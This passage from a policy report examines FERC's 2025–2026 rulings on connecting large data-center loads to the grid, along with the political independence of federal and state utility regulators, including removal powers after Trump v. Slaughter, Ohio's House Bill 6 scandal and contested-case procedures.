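| Non-firm contract demand | 100 MW, when the grid has room |

The main benefit for developers is speed. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a data center that wanted full service would probably have had to wait for every upgrade. Other customers could also benefit, because they often pay part of the cost of upgrades, and a data center that reserves 100 MW instead of 500 MW may need fewer of them.

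FERC also told PJM to revise its "netting" rules, which let customers subtract the power they generate on site from their recorded demand. Under those rules, a 500 MW data center with a 500 MW plant on site could appear to need no transmission. The change applies only to customers above a size threshold, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2025), so it should not affect small sites with their own generators.

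The new services depend on data centers staying within their limits when something goes wrong. Commissioner Judy Chang warned in June 2026 that these services would mean running the grid "tighter", with more reliance on batteries, control systems and backup supplies. The 2024 and 2026 events in Virginia support her concern, because in both, data centers' controls acted in ways grid operators had not planned for.

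In June 2026, FERC largely upheld its December findings, according to the National Law Review. It accepted some of PJM's proposed rules, rejected others and set certain rates and terms itself. The case had taken almost 16 months by then, and PJM still had to file more changes. Developers can build a data center in one to two years, so many of the projects that prompted the case could be running before all the rules are final.

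### The Southwest Power Pool's own proposal

The Southwest Power Pool proposed its own rules for large loads, including the ramp limits and remote disconnection described earlier, and FERC approved them on January 14, 2026. Because the proposal came from the Southwest Power Pool, FERC had to decide only whether it was reasonable, without first finding fault with the existing tariff. FERC found that rapid growth in large loads created unusual problems for the region, which justified extra studies and controls.

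An applicant pays a nonrefundable $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for the first study. If the site needs a detailed simulation of very fast electrical disturbances, the applicant deposits another $200,000. FERC expected the deposits to discourage speculative requests. For a 200 MW project, the $310,000 total comes to $1,550 per megawatt, about five times the highest study fee in Ohio for a site of average size.

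The same decision created a faster process for connecting power plants that will serve only a large load no more than two substations away. Because the power travels a short distance, the plant and load together usually need fewer upgrades than if engineers studied each separately.

On June 5 FERC approved another service for large loads in the region, under which the operator can interrupt their power. Customers can use it for up to seven years while they arrange firm supplies or wait for upgrades. The time limit is meant to stop them from relying on interruptible power permanently. It may be hard to enforce, because that would mean cutting off a working data center, probably over the objections of its owner and the local government.

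### The energy secretary's directive

Under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, the energy secretary can propose rules that FERC must consider but does not have to adopt. On October 23, 2025, Secretary Wright used this power to propose standard procedures and agreements for connecting large loads, including those that share a connection with a power plant. He also wanted grid operators to study loads and power plants together, since putting them near each other could reduce the upgrades that either needs.

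The proposal rested on a broader legal claim than anything FERC had decided for PJM. According to the law firm White & Case, the Energy Department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over the connection of large loads to the transmission system. States have traditionally overseen how retail customers connect, so a national rule on that basis would have shifted a significant part of their work to FERC.

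FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments. Many companies wanted clear and consistent rules, and many utilities and consumer groups wanted protection from costs that data centers might leave behind. Commissioner David LaCerte said commenters also pleaded for flexibility and regional solutions. Utility Dive reported that Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, agreed that data centers were growing far faster than anyone could build power plants but warned federal regulators against hasty action that might infringe on local authority.

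The White House also put pressure on PJM directly. On January 16, 2026, its National Energy Dominance Council met the governors of all 13 PJM states, who issued a statement of principles calling for an emergency auction by September to buy new generating capacity. Utilities and other suppliers serving new data centers would pay for that capacity unless the data centers had secured their own or agreed to accept power cuts. PJM's board announced plans for such an auction the same day. It also proposed "connect and manage", under which some new large loads would have to reduce their power use before PJM turned to the customers it pays to reduce theirs.

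On April 16 FERC said it agreed with the secretary that reform on large loads was urgently needed, and said it intended to act. It did not say it would adopt his rule.

### Six orders instead of a national rule

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend their tariffs or change them. The six cover PJM's territory, New England, New York, California and much of the central United States, but not most of Texas. FERC grouped its demands into five areas. The examples in this table come mainly from the PJM order:

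| Area | What FERC wanted the operators to address |
|---|---|
| Applications and studies | Deposits that rise at each stage, disclosure of duplicate requests, and results within 60 to 90 days |
| Cost shifting | Published upgrade costs, and agreements that make the buyer of transmission responsible for costs if a large load fails to arrive |
| Co-location | Clear terms for loads at power plants, which PJM was already addressing in its separate case |
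| Flexible loads | New services for customers that can limit their use of the grid |
| Nearby power plants | A process for studying a power plant together with a large load close to it |

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts, so a 30 MW data center would have come under the secretary's proposal but not FERC's suggested definition. The operators also had 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation for large loads.

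Section 206 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC replace a tariff, but FERC must first find the existing one unlawful. In June it made only a preliminary finding. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders changed no tariff and prescribed no rules. FERC strongly encouraged operators to propose their own solutions under section 205, which gives them an advantage because FERC must accept a just and reasonable proposal even if it would have preferred something else.

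All five commissioners supported the PJM order. Four wrote concurrences, and Chairman Laura Swett praised the six orders publicly. LaCerte wrote that if PJM failed to produce an adequate plan, he was ready to play "jurisdictional hardball" and FERC would dictate the solution.

The official reason for avoiding a national rule was that the six operators have different markets and had made different amounts of progress. That reason is sensible because the Southwest Power Pool already had a process for large loads and PJM was revising its co-location rules, and one set of instructions might have disrupted both. Regional cases also let FERC learn from one operator's mistakes before it approves another's plan.

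This approach also has drawbacks. It does not cover regions without a grid operator, including much of the Southeast, although FERC left the secretary's proposal open for possible use there. It also requires six sets of hearings on many of the same questions. Chang pointed out that restrictions on private contacts would apply in all of them, so commissioners could not discuss the issues informally with state regulators, which they could do when writing a general rule.

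The orders also kept most of FERC's existing approach to costs. Commissioner Lindsay See explained that FERC would continue to put most upgrade costs into the rates that all transmission customers pay. Under that approach, existing customers would still pay more in the earlier example of a newcomer that adds $60 million a year in costs. The proposed agreements would help if the newcomer never arrived or left early, but Chang doubted they would be enough. She warned that a promise of revenue may not protect other customers if nobody compares it with the actual cost of serving the large load.

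### Did FERC follow the secretary?

FERC's announcement gives some support to the view that it was obeying the secretary by other means. FERC said the orders advanced his directives and would help the country lead the global race on AI, and LaCerte wrote of moving at "breakneck pace" to win that race. The six orders came out on the same day and raised largely the same issues, so they look more like a national policy than the word "tailored" suggests. Each operator also had to respond to commissioners who had already said its tariff appeared unlawful.

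But FERC had opened its PJM case eight months before the secretary's letter. By June it had also approved the Southwest Power Pool's rules, and it drew on both decisions in the new orders. Given this record, FERC would probably have done more about large loads without a directive. It also declined to claim the broad authority that the secretary wanted. Chang said she hoped this would reassure state regulators, and LaCerte described it as considerable restraint. Sorg and Paullin (2026) likewise concluded in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had done less than the administration wanted, though it had put the operators on a "short leash".

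FERC's restraint is weaker evidence of independence from the secretary than it may seem, because an obedient commission could also have chosen the narrower route to help the secretary's policy survive. A national rule that took over part of the states' role would have invited lawsuits, and a court might have struck it down. LaCerte's warning shows that at least one commissioner wanted to keep the broader claim in reserve.

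The secretary probably affected the timing and breadth of the orders, while FERC decided how much authority to claim. Congress gave him the power to put a proposal on FERC's agenda, so his using it is compatible with FERC's independent judgment as long as FERC remains free to reject the proposal. FERC's independence is harder to judge from the content of the June orders because FERC and the secretary agreed on the main goal of connecting data centers faster.

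### FERC rejects most of PJM's plan

As data centers arrived faster than power plants, PJM's market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads. According to RTO Insider, FERC denied the complaint, saying it was considering the issues in other cases and expected PJM to propose an emergency auction and a connect-and-manage system. PJM then filed both proposals, but FERC approved neither in full.

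FERC dealt with the auction first. PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30 to October 21, but FERC approved only part of the plan and objected to how the plan would divide the costs (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). PJM postponed the auction and so missed the September date the governors had set.

On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads. The plan would have let a new data center join the grid without bringing new power supplies if it agreed that PJM could cut its power first in a shortage. FERC found that this scheme intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC also rejected PJM's "bring your own new capacity" rules. It kept two small parts of the plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). Better tracking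 of large customers appears to have survived, judging by Breslin's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (2026).

The finding on state authority is probably consistent with FERC's approval of the Southwest Power Pool's rules, which also allow cuts to large loads, because the reasons for the cuts differ. An operator that disconnects a data center to prevent damage to a transmission line is running the transmission system, which FERC regulates. PJM wanted to decide who should go without power when there are too few power plants, but states have most of the authority over generation and retail service. The Southwest Power Pool's interruptible service also covers generation shortages, but customers choose it in return for an earlier connection.

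The discrimination concern is clearer because PJM's rule would have covered only some new large loads, so two data centers of the same size could have had different rights in a shortage. PJM's best defense is that the newer data center made the shortage worse and knew the terms when it applied. Ohio's commission accepted a similar argument when it created a separate class for data centers.

SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reports that the decision leaves the issue largely in the hands of states. A state can require its own data centers to lose power first, but a shortage in PJM crosses state lines. Suppose the region is short by 1,000 MW and operators spread the cuts in proportion to demand. A state with a fifth of the demand would bear 200 MW of cuts, and its neighbors would bear the other 800, even if its new data centers had caused the whole shortage.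 A state that wants to attract data centers therefore has little reason to make them lose power first.

The October decision is better evidence of FERC's independence than the June orders. The White House and the governors had wanted PJM to move quickly, but FERC blocked much of what PJM produced. FERC also applied a limit on federal power similar to the one it had set for itself in June, even though a broader reading would have been convenient.

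The evidence is still mixed, because FERC did not clearly rule against anyone powerful. Under the January principles, a data center could agree to power cuts to avoid paying for new capacity, but the cuts were not required. Data center companies lost a faster way to connect but avoided a rule that would have cut their power first. The governors could welcome a decision that protected state authority, even if they disliked the delay.

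The Energy Department was meanwhile pressing for stronger protection of other customers. Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026), published the day before the October order, describes a "rare filing at FERC" from the department. The department argued that tracking whether projects start up, shrink or disappear could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them. The filing probably came too late to have much effect on FERC's decision, but it at least made the argument public, so PJM and others could answer it.

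### The November proposals

The major grid operators filed their proposals for large loads on Monday, November 16. That date is consistent with the longest delay FERC had offered in June, when it gave operators 60 days to respond and let them ask for a pause of up to 90 more. The full period would have ended on Sunday, November 15.

PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost disclosure. A joint review is close to what the secretary had proposed and Commissioner David Rosner had argued for in June, because it can show when a new plant and a new data center would offset each other's effect on the grid.

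In June FERC said that studies of large loads should take no more than 60 to 90 days. The proposed review could take a year, at least four times as long. The secretary and the companies had also wanted much faster answers. PJM can argue that a joint study covers far more than a study of one data center, and that rushed studies missed the risks that appeared in Virginia. If FERC approves the longer review, a data center in PJM may wait a year for an answer.

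## Appointment, removal and political override of regulators

The president nominates FERC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. In June 2026, the Supreme Court made it much easier for a president to dismiss members of such bodies. Politicians can also influence a regulator by choosing its members, letting their terms run out, controlling its budget, or passing a law that replaces its decision, and some of these methods leave little public trace.

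BPA signed its first aluminum contract after a change of leadership. J.D. Ross, who led the agency and did not favor smelters, died in 1939 while Congress was pressing it about its low revenue. President Roosevelt put Frank Banks of the Bureau of Reclamation in temporary charge. Banks was a conservative Republican whose ties to private business made him unpopular with New Deal Democrats and supporters of public power, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. After about four months, Roosevelt replaced him with Paul Raver, who signed the contract.

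One person ran BPA, so a new administrator could completely change its policy toward smelters. Nobody had to dismiss or overrule Ross for that to happen. Roosevelt may not have been thinking about aluminum when he chose Raver, but the appointment still put Raver in charge of that policy.

### How FERC's members get and keep their seats

Congress divided FERC's power among five commissioners, which makes a sudden change harder. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, the president nominates each commissioner and the Senate must confirm them. Terms last five years, and one normally ends each year. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. If a commissioner leaves early, the replacement serves only the rest of that term. A commissioner whose term has ended can stay until a successor takes office, but not past the end of the session of Congress in which the term expired.

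By law, the president may remove a FERC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction lawyers call a removal protection. FERC is formally part of the Energy Department, but the department's officials may not supervise or direct the commissioners.

A new president may take office with all five seats on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission filled, three of them by members of the other party. If the first two terms to end belong to members of the president's own party, the president has to wait until the middle of the third year to replace a commissioner from the other party. Most presidents wait less because commissioners often leave early. President Biden got a Democratic majority after about 11 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)* (2025).

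From January 2009 to April 2025, FERC had all five commissioners in only 46 percent of months, and it was evenly divided between the parties in 29 percent. It needs three commissioners present (a quorum) to act, and a majority of those present decides, so two commissioners can set national policy when only three attend.

The president chooses FERC's chair from among its members without Senate approval. The chair manages the staff and in practice decides which matters come to a vote, so a new president can change the agenda on his first day. In January 2017 President Trump made Cheryl LaFleur acting chair in place of Norman Bay. Bay then resigned, and FERC went six months without a quorum, during which it could not make new rules or give final approval to major gas pipelines.

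Utilities can benefit when FERC cannot act. If FERC lacks a quorum or splits 2–2, a utility's proposed rate change can take effect automatically after 60 days. In October 2021, a 2–2 split let a group of southeastern utilities set up a regional power market this way. FERC encouraged grid operators to file their own proposals for large loads in 2026, and if it lost its quorum, such filings could take effect without a decision on whether they are fair.

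### How FERC changed in 2025 without a dismissal

In April 2025 the White House asked FERC Commissioner Willie Phillips, a Democrat and former chair, to leave, although his term had more than a year to run. *White House asks FERC's Phillips to step down* (Morehouse, 2025) reports him saying that the request did not surprise him and that he had already planned to go. His departure left two Republicans and two Democrats and gave Trump a seat to fill. *Phillips' departure tees up FERC Republican majority* (Camacho, 2025) notes that several Democrats on other commissions sued to get their jobs back after Trump tried to fire them. Because Phillips resigned, no court had to decide whether the president could have forced him out.

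Six weeks later Trump declined to renominate the chairman, Mark Christie, a Republican whose term was about to end. Christie learned of his replacement from a media inquiry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC chairman Christie says Swett to replace him* (2025). The decision also surprised lawmakers of both parties, Portuondo and Cama reported in *Trump surprises lawmakers with FERC move* (2025). A president can lawfully let a term end without giving a reason, but any commissioner who hoped for a second term could see that broad support in Congress had not been enough for Christie.

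The Senate confirmed Laura Swett and David LaCerte to FERC on October 7 in a 51–47 vote on a group of nominees. The vote gave Republicans a 3–2 majority, according to S&P Global's *Senate confirms US FERC members, sealing Republican majority at agency* (2025). LaCerte's term ran only to June 2026, so he would soon need the president's support if he wanted another. Trump made Swett chairman on October 23, according to FERC, the same day Secretary Wright sent his proposal on large loads. She was the fourth person to hold the job that year, after Phillips, Christie and the Democrat David Rosner.

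The president had replaced two of the five members and chosen a new chair three times without removing anyone for cause, which suggests that the removal protection had provided only limited independence. It probably still mattered to the members who stayed, because the law would have supported a commissioner who refused to resign and went to court.

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including FERC, to submit major rules for White House review. Neil Chatterjee, who led FERC during Trump's first term, said that if the chair had to clear everything with the White House, the job would become "basically a staff position", according to S&P Global's *Former FERC chair 'deeply concerned' over threat to agency's independence* (2025). The order as described covers rules, not decisions about one grid operator's tariff, so FERC may have avoided that review when it chose six separate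 tariff cases over a national rule in June 2026, whether or not it meant to.

Wright had a weaker tool, because FERC had to take final action on his proposal but did not have to adopt it, as Gibson Dunn's *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking* explains. Wright (2025) asked for final action by April 30, 2026, but FERC issued its six orders seven weeks later. The Department of Energy (2026) still applauded them.

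### Budgets and staff

Politicians who cannot dismiss a regulator can try to leave the agency without enough staff to do its work. FERC has some protection because it charges the companies it regulates for the full cost of its operations, so cutting its budget saves taxpayers nothing. But Congress must still approve its spending each year, and its budget request passes through the Energy Department and the White House budget office.

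The law makes it harder for the department or the White House to hide a cut to FERC's budget request. The department's request must show how much FERC originally asked for and include FERC's own assessment of its needs. When FERC sends the White House its comments on a bill, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. Congress can then see whether the administration has overruled FERC, but it does not have to restore the money.

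FERC's staff shrank in 2025 despite its funding from industry fees. By August it had 1,478 regular employees, 4 percent fewer than the 1,539 in that year's budget. About 55 people had accepted the administration's offer to resign in return for temporary pay, and Christie expected total losses of about 9 percent. Other agencies lost far more, but losing even a few engineers and lawyers matters when applications are rising, and FERC cannot use companies' fees to replace them if the administration doesn't want to hire.

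### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The law protected them from removal in the same words that protect FERC's members. Trump did not accuse either of neglect or misconduct, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

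Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's first words on the presidency, which give "the executive Power" to one person. He reasoned that a president has to rely on other officials to carry out the laws, and that voters can hold the president responsible for those officials' actions only if he can remove them. The majority concluded that Congress may not limit the president's reasons for dismissing anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf.

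The contrary precedent was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the FTC's removal protection on the theory that the commission's work was closer to that of a legislature or a court. Roberts answered that the FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them and sues on behalf of the United States, all of which the Court now treats as executive power. The majority overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

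Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the old rule in building agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared part of her concern. Congress gave these commissions the power to make rules and judge cases when it expected them to be independent of the president, and the ruling puts those powers under his control. Gorsuch wants the courts to return those powers to Congress and to judges. He doubts that Congress can reclaim them itself, because a president would probably veto the attempt.

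*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned only the FTC. But FERC, like the FTC, writes rules, decides cases and fines companies, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the removal protection for FERC's commissioners is almost certainly invalid too. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) more cautiously describes such provisions as on "precarious legal footing".

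### What a president could now do to FERC

Sotomayor pointed out that FERC's other safeguards lose much of their force if the president can dismiss members at will. Consider again a new president who finds three opponents and two members of his own party:

| Opponents dismissed | Members left (president's party–other party) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2–3 | Other party has a majority |
| One | 2–2 | Deadlock on party-line votes |
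| Two | 2–1 | President's party has a majority |
| Three | 2–0 | No quorum |

He could therefore gain a majority on his first day instead of in his third year, without needing the Senate to confirm anyone. The limit of three members per party would not stop him, because it does not guarantee the other party any seats. The FTC had only two members left when the Court ruled.

The quorum rule is now a more useful protection. If a president keeps only three commissioners, FERC needs all of them present to act, so one opponent among them could block it by staying away. If the president dismissed that commissioner, FERC could not act again until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The rule constrains a president most when he wants FERC to approve something. If he is content for FERC to do nothing, or for a utility's proposal to take effect by default, a commission without a quorum may suit him.

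The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a supermajority vote. If FERC needed four votes to act, a president whose party can hold only three seats would have to persuade at least one member from outside it, and firing the opposition members would leave FERC without enough votes to act. But two members could then block any decision. FERC has had at least one vacancy for most of the past 16 years, and under a four-vote rule a single vacancy would require every decision to be unanimous.

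### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Trump could not remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while the case continued. Trump had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. The Court held that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It also upheld the law that allows removal only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

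The majority relied on the First Congress's creation of a national bank whose directors did not answer to the president, and saw the Federal Reserve as that bank's successor. FERC has no such predecessor, since federal regulation of electric power began with a 1920 law on dams. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

The practical case for independence is similar for the Federal Reserve and FERC. A president facing an election has a reason to want low interest rates even if inflation follows, and low electricity bills even if utilities put off building power lines that the region will need in ten years. Richard Glick, who chaired FERC under Biden, told Utility Dive that the Court could have thought more clearly about what FERC does for the economy. His criticism is fair if the test is the harm that politics could do, but the Court used a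 different test.

### Former commissioners' warnings

Glick and several other former commissioners, appointed by presidents of both parties, expect the damage to come gradually. Allison Clements worries that FERC could lose its quorum indefinitely. LaFleur and Chatterjee think good candidates may decline to serve, especially late in a president's term, when they might face a difficult Senate confirmation for only a short time in office. Glick fears that FERC will reverse its policies whenever the White House changes hands, as the Environmental Protection Agency often does. A company deciding whether to build a power line would then have to guess the results of several elections.

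Some of these former commissioners now have a stake in FERC's decisions. LaFleur chairs the board of New England's grid operator, and Chatterjee works for a clean-energy company. But they know how commissioners respond to pressure, and none of their predictions depends on a president firing anyone. Chatterjee said a commissioner who writes an aggressive dissent might attract the White House's attention and be fired. If he is right, the first sign could be that commissioners stop writing such dissents.

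That will be hard for outsiders to detect, because FERC's orders on large loads were unanimous even before the ruling. A sudden fall in dissents on subjects that used to divide the members would be better evidence than more unanimous votes on large loads, although a president who replaced his critics with allies would produce the same pattern.

### The case for accountability

Supporters of the ruling object to giving so much power to officials whom voters cannot remove even indirectly. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, describes the officials protected from removal as having "no meaningful check on their power". This is overstated, because courts review their decisions and Congress can change the laws they administer. But households with high electricity bills cannot vote against FERC, and before the ruling a president could blame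 its members for decisions he had no power to stop.

Mark Chenoweth, whose legal group supported Trump in the case, told Farah that the ruling solves the problem of "insubordinate subordinates" (*Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence*, 2026). He doubts there will be many firings if the other party controls a chamber of Congress. LaCerte also welcomed the ruling, and said a commissioner who gives in for fear of being fired probably never deserved the job.

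LaCerte's standard is admirable but hard to rely on. Removal protections are meant to get honest decisions from ordinary people who need their jobs. A president can also choose successors who will comply without pressure. The accountability argument is more persuasive, but it depends on voters knowing what the president did. Voters will notice a firing, but they are unlikely to hear about a phone call in which an aide mentions the possibility of one.

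Christie agrees with the Court's ruling but asked whether the White House will now tell FERC how to decide a rate case, and he fears that companies will lobby the administration instead of presenting evidence. Swett replied that the ruling does not affect FERC's ban on private contacts about pending cases. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School can imagine a president arguing that the ban is unconstitutional when applied to him.

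Trump quickly used his new authority elsewhere, removing members of a bipartisan election commission before the midterms. FERC may be a less attractive target because the administration needs it to approve pipelines and data-center connections, and a mistake could affect grid reliability. FERC was still voting on orders at its November 19 meeting, according to its *Summaries* (2026), so it had kept at least a quorum.

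FERC's members had almost certainly lost their legal protection from removal by October, when they rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads. The decision is therefore somewhat better evidence that they were still willing to disappoint the White House. The evidence would be stronger if the president had publicly supported the plan's details.

### Elected and appointed state commissions

State law, not *Slaughter*, determines whether a governor can dismiss a state utility commissioner, because that case concerns the federal Constitution's rules on the presidency. In most states the governor appoints commissioners, usually with the legislature's approval. In about ten, mostly in the South and the Great Plains, voters elect them.

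The argument for electing regulators is that electricity rarely decides a governor's race. Voters choose a governor for many reasons, while a utility cares intensely about who sits on the commission, so a governor can appoint regulators the utility likes and lose few votes. In a separate election for the commission, rates are the main issue. In a 2003 study of American states, the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that elected regulators tended to favor consumers more than appointed ones did.

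However, low rates alone don't show that regulation is good. A commissioner facing election, like a president, is tempted to keep bills down now and leave the cost of new equipment to a successor. Candidates also need campaign money, and the people most willing to give it often have cases before the commission. States that elect their regulators may also have cheaper power for other reasons, such as local coal or gas, which makes it hard to compare states.

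Elections also give regulators more reason to welcome or resist a large new customer, depending on local opinion. Chelan County's elected utility commissioners faced residents who worried about miners' effect on their rates, and later had to decide how much to ask of ALCOA, a major employer. In both cases, they answered to voters who also owned the utility. A statewide commission regulating a private company must also weigh the interests of shareholders, including those who live out of state and can't vote there.

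### House Bill 6 and the limits of formal independence

Ohio's appointed commission has many of FERC's safeguards, but they did not prevent one of the largest corruption scandals in the state's history. The commission's five members serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may come from one party, and the governor chooses from names proposed by a nominating council.

In July 2019 Ohio passed House Bill 6, which made electricity customers across the state subsidize two nuclear plants owned by a bankrupt subsidiary of FirstEnergy, a large utility. FirstEnergy and its subsidiary secretly gave about $60 million to a political group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House. He used the money to win the speakership, pass the bill and defeat an attempt to repeal the law by referendum. A federal jury convicted him in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in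 prison.

In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to a company controlled by Sam Randazzo, shortly before he became the commission's chairman in 2019, so that he would advance its interests in that job. Later in 2019, the commission dropped a requirement that FirstEnergy file a rate case in 2024 that could have lowered its rates. Randazzo resigned in 2020 after the FBI searched his home. He denied wrongdoing and died in 2024 before standing trial.

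Staggered terms and party limits are meant to stop a politician from taking over a commission, but they do little to stop a company from paying the chairman. Strong removal protection could have helped Randazzo keep his job if he had refused to resign, which is an argument for making officials easier to dismiss. But the elected speaker was also corrupt, so giving politicians more control over the commission would not obviously have protected customers. Federal investigators, who answered to neither the company nor the state, exposed the scheme.

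### Changing the law or the proposal

House Bill 6 also shows how a legislature can bypass a regulator. Lawmakers ordered customers to subsidize the nuclear plants, so the plants' owner did not have to persuade the commission in a rate case that customers should pay. The legislature repealed the subsidy in 2021.

Whether an override is good depends partly on how openly lawmakers make it. In 1980, Congress openly made the Northwest's smelters subsidize household rates. Mississippi lawmakers instead took away the state commission's authority to review contracts between utilities and data centers, so they never had to defend overruling a particular decision.

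Politicians can also try to change a proposal before it reaches the regulator. The White House and the governors did this in January 2026 when they called for an emergency auction, and PJM's board promptly agreed to hold one. PJM is a grid operator, not a government agency, and neither the president nor the governors can dismiss its board. But they can make its work much harder, since states control where power plants go and can threaten to leave PJM.

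PJM's board may simply have agreed with those urging an auction, which was a reasonable response to PJM's shortage of power plants. But influence before a proposal reaches FERC is valuable because FERC has to accept any proposal that is just and reasonable. Anyone who shapes the proposal can therefore shape the result without contacting a commissioner. This influence has limits, since FERC later refused to approve the whole auction plan.

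## Hearing records, opposing parties and court review

Even where a governor appoints every member of a utility commission, the commissioners have to give written reasons for a contested rate decision and base them on evidence that opponents have had a chance to challenge. Politicians may still want favors for a company, but these procedures make a favor more public and harder to defend in court. One of the fullest records of how well the procedures work comes from the Northwest, where BPA's other customers sued over its payments to smelters and won twice.

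### From application to appeal

Suppose a company wants a discounted rate for a new factory, and the governor supports the request. If other customers object, the commission decides the request in a contested case, a proceeding that settles the rights of particular parties after a hearing. The utility files the proposed rate with supporting evidence, and the commission announces the case to the public. Customers who would pay for the discount can then ask to intervene, which would make them parties with the right to present evidence. The terms of the deal become public unless the commission keeps them secret.

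In discovery, the parties send each other written questions and demand documents, which can expose a company's exaggerations. If a smelter says it will close without a discount, for example, opponents can ask for its production costs and the forecasts it gave its lenders.

Witnesses testify under oath, mostly in writing, and the other parties' lawyers cross-examine them. Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying, and those who have overstated their case may have to make a damaging admission under cross-examination. In Ohio's data-center case, the industry witness who had assumed a single new power line made such an admission.

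The commissioners must then explain their decision in a written order. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) point out in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* that commissioners cannot ignore an opponent's argument, because a court may overturn an order that has no reasonable basis in the evidence. In a 2006 case they describe, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for $337 million more a year and an 11 percent return for its shareholders. A consumer group's expert used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission didn't adopt the group's figure, but it allowed only 10.045 percent, slightly less than the 10.19 percent its own staff had recommended.

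A party that loses usually has to ask the commission for a rehearing before going to court. On appeal, judges ask whether the commission followed the law and had enough evidence, not whether they would have made the same choice. They often send a defective order back to the commission for a new decision, so the company can't fully rely on its discount until the appeals are over.

A commissioner who wants to please the governor can still choose the expert whose answer suits them both, but that expert has to testify under oath, and the commissioner has to explain in writing why the opposing expert was wrong.

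### Private contacts about pending cases

Federal law bans ex parte contacts, which are private communications about the merits of a pending case between decision-makers and interested people outside the agency. The ban is meant to keep companies from settling the outcome of a hearing in private with a commissioner. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, requires an official who receives such a message to put it in the public record. The agency can also make the party responsible show why it should not lose the case as a result.

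Rulemakings allow freer contact with the agency because a rule applies to a whole industry, much like a statute, and the agency benefits from hearing many views. Farah notes that the public and the rest of the executive branch normally give input. An agency's choice of procedure therefore affects who may talk to it. When FERC chose six tariff cases over a national rule, it ruled out private lobbying by data center companies and informal talks with state regulators.

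Whether the ban applies to the president is less certain. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 1993 that it did. Environmental groups had alleged that the White House privately pressed members of a committee deciding whether to exempt Oregon timber sales from the Endangered Species Act. The government argued that the president was not an outsider to a committee of his own officials. The court disagreed, even though the president could dismiss most of the members. The power to fire FERC's commissioners therefore does not automatically give the president a right to lobby them in private. But other appeals courts need not follow that ruling, and the Supreme Court's broad view of presidential control in *Trump v. Slaughter* could support a different answer.

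FERC's chair, Laura Swett, says the ban on private contacts survives *Slaughter* because it rests on the due process requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act. Her reading is sound, since the Supreme Court ruled only on dismissals. When asked who might call her, though, she declined to discuss hypotheticals. Critics such as Christie worry more about what will happen in practice, because a commissioner who receives an improper call from the White House has to report someone who may be able to get that commissioner fired.

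A president may be able to put pressure on a commissioner without contacting them during a case. In a 1926 opinion on the dismissal of a postmaster, Chief Justice William Howard Taft suggested that a president could not properly control an official's decision in a court-like proceeding, but could later remove the official because of it. If that is still the law, the ban on private contacts protects the hearing but does not prevent the president from removing a commissioner over the decision afterward.

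### Commission staff and consumer advocates

Households rarely intervene in rate cases themselves. The Ormet discounts cost a typical household roughly $2 a month, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The commission's own accountants, engineers and economists can partly make up for this absence by testing the applicant's figures. In many cases they take part as a separate party, and the commission assigns other employees to advise the commissioners. But the staff who take part as a party still work for the commission, which decides the case.

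Partly for this reason, 33 states have created public consumer advocates, who can examine a utility's filings, present witnesses and appeal to the courts. Governors appoint the head advocate in 15 of these states and attorneys general in seven, according to Fremeth and colleagues. An advocate is therefore independent of the commission but not always of the governor. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

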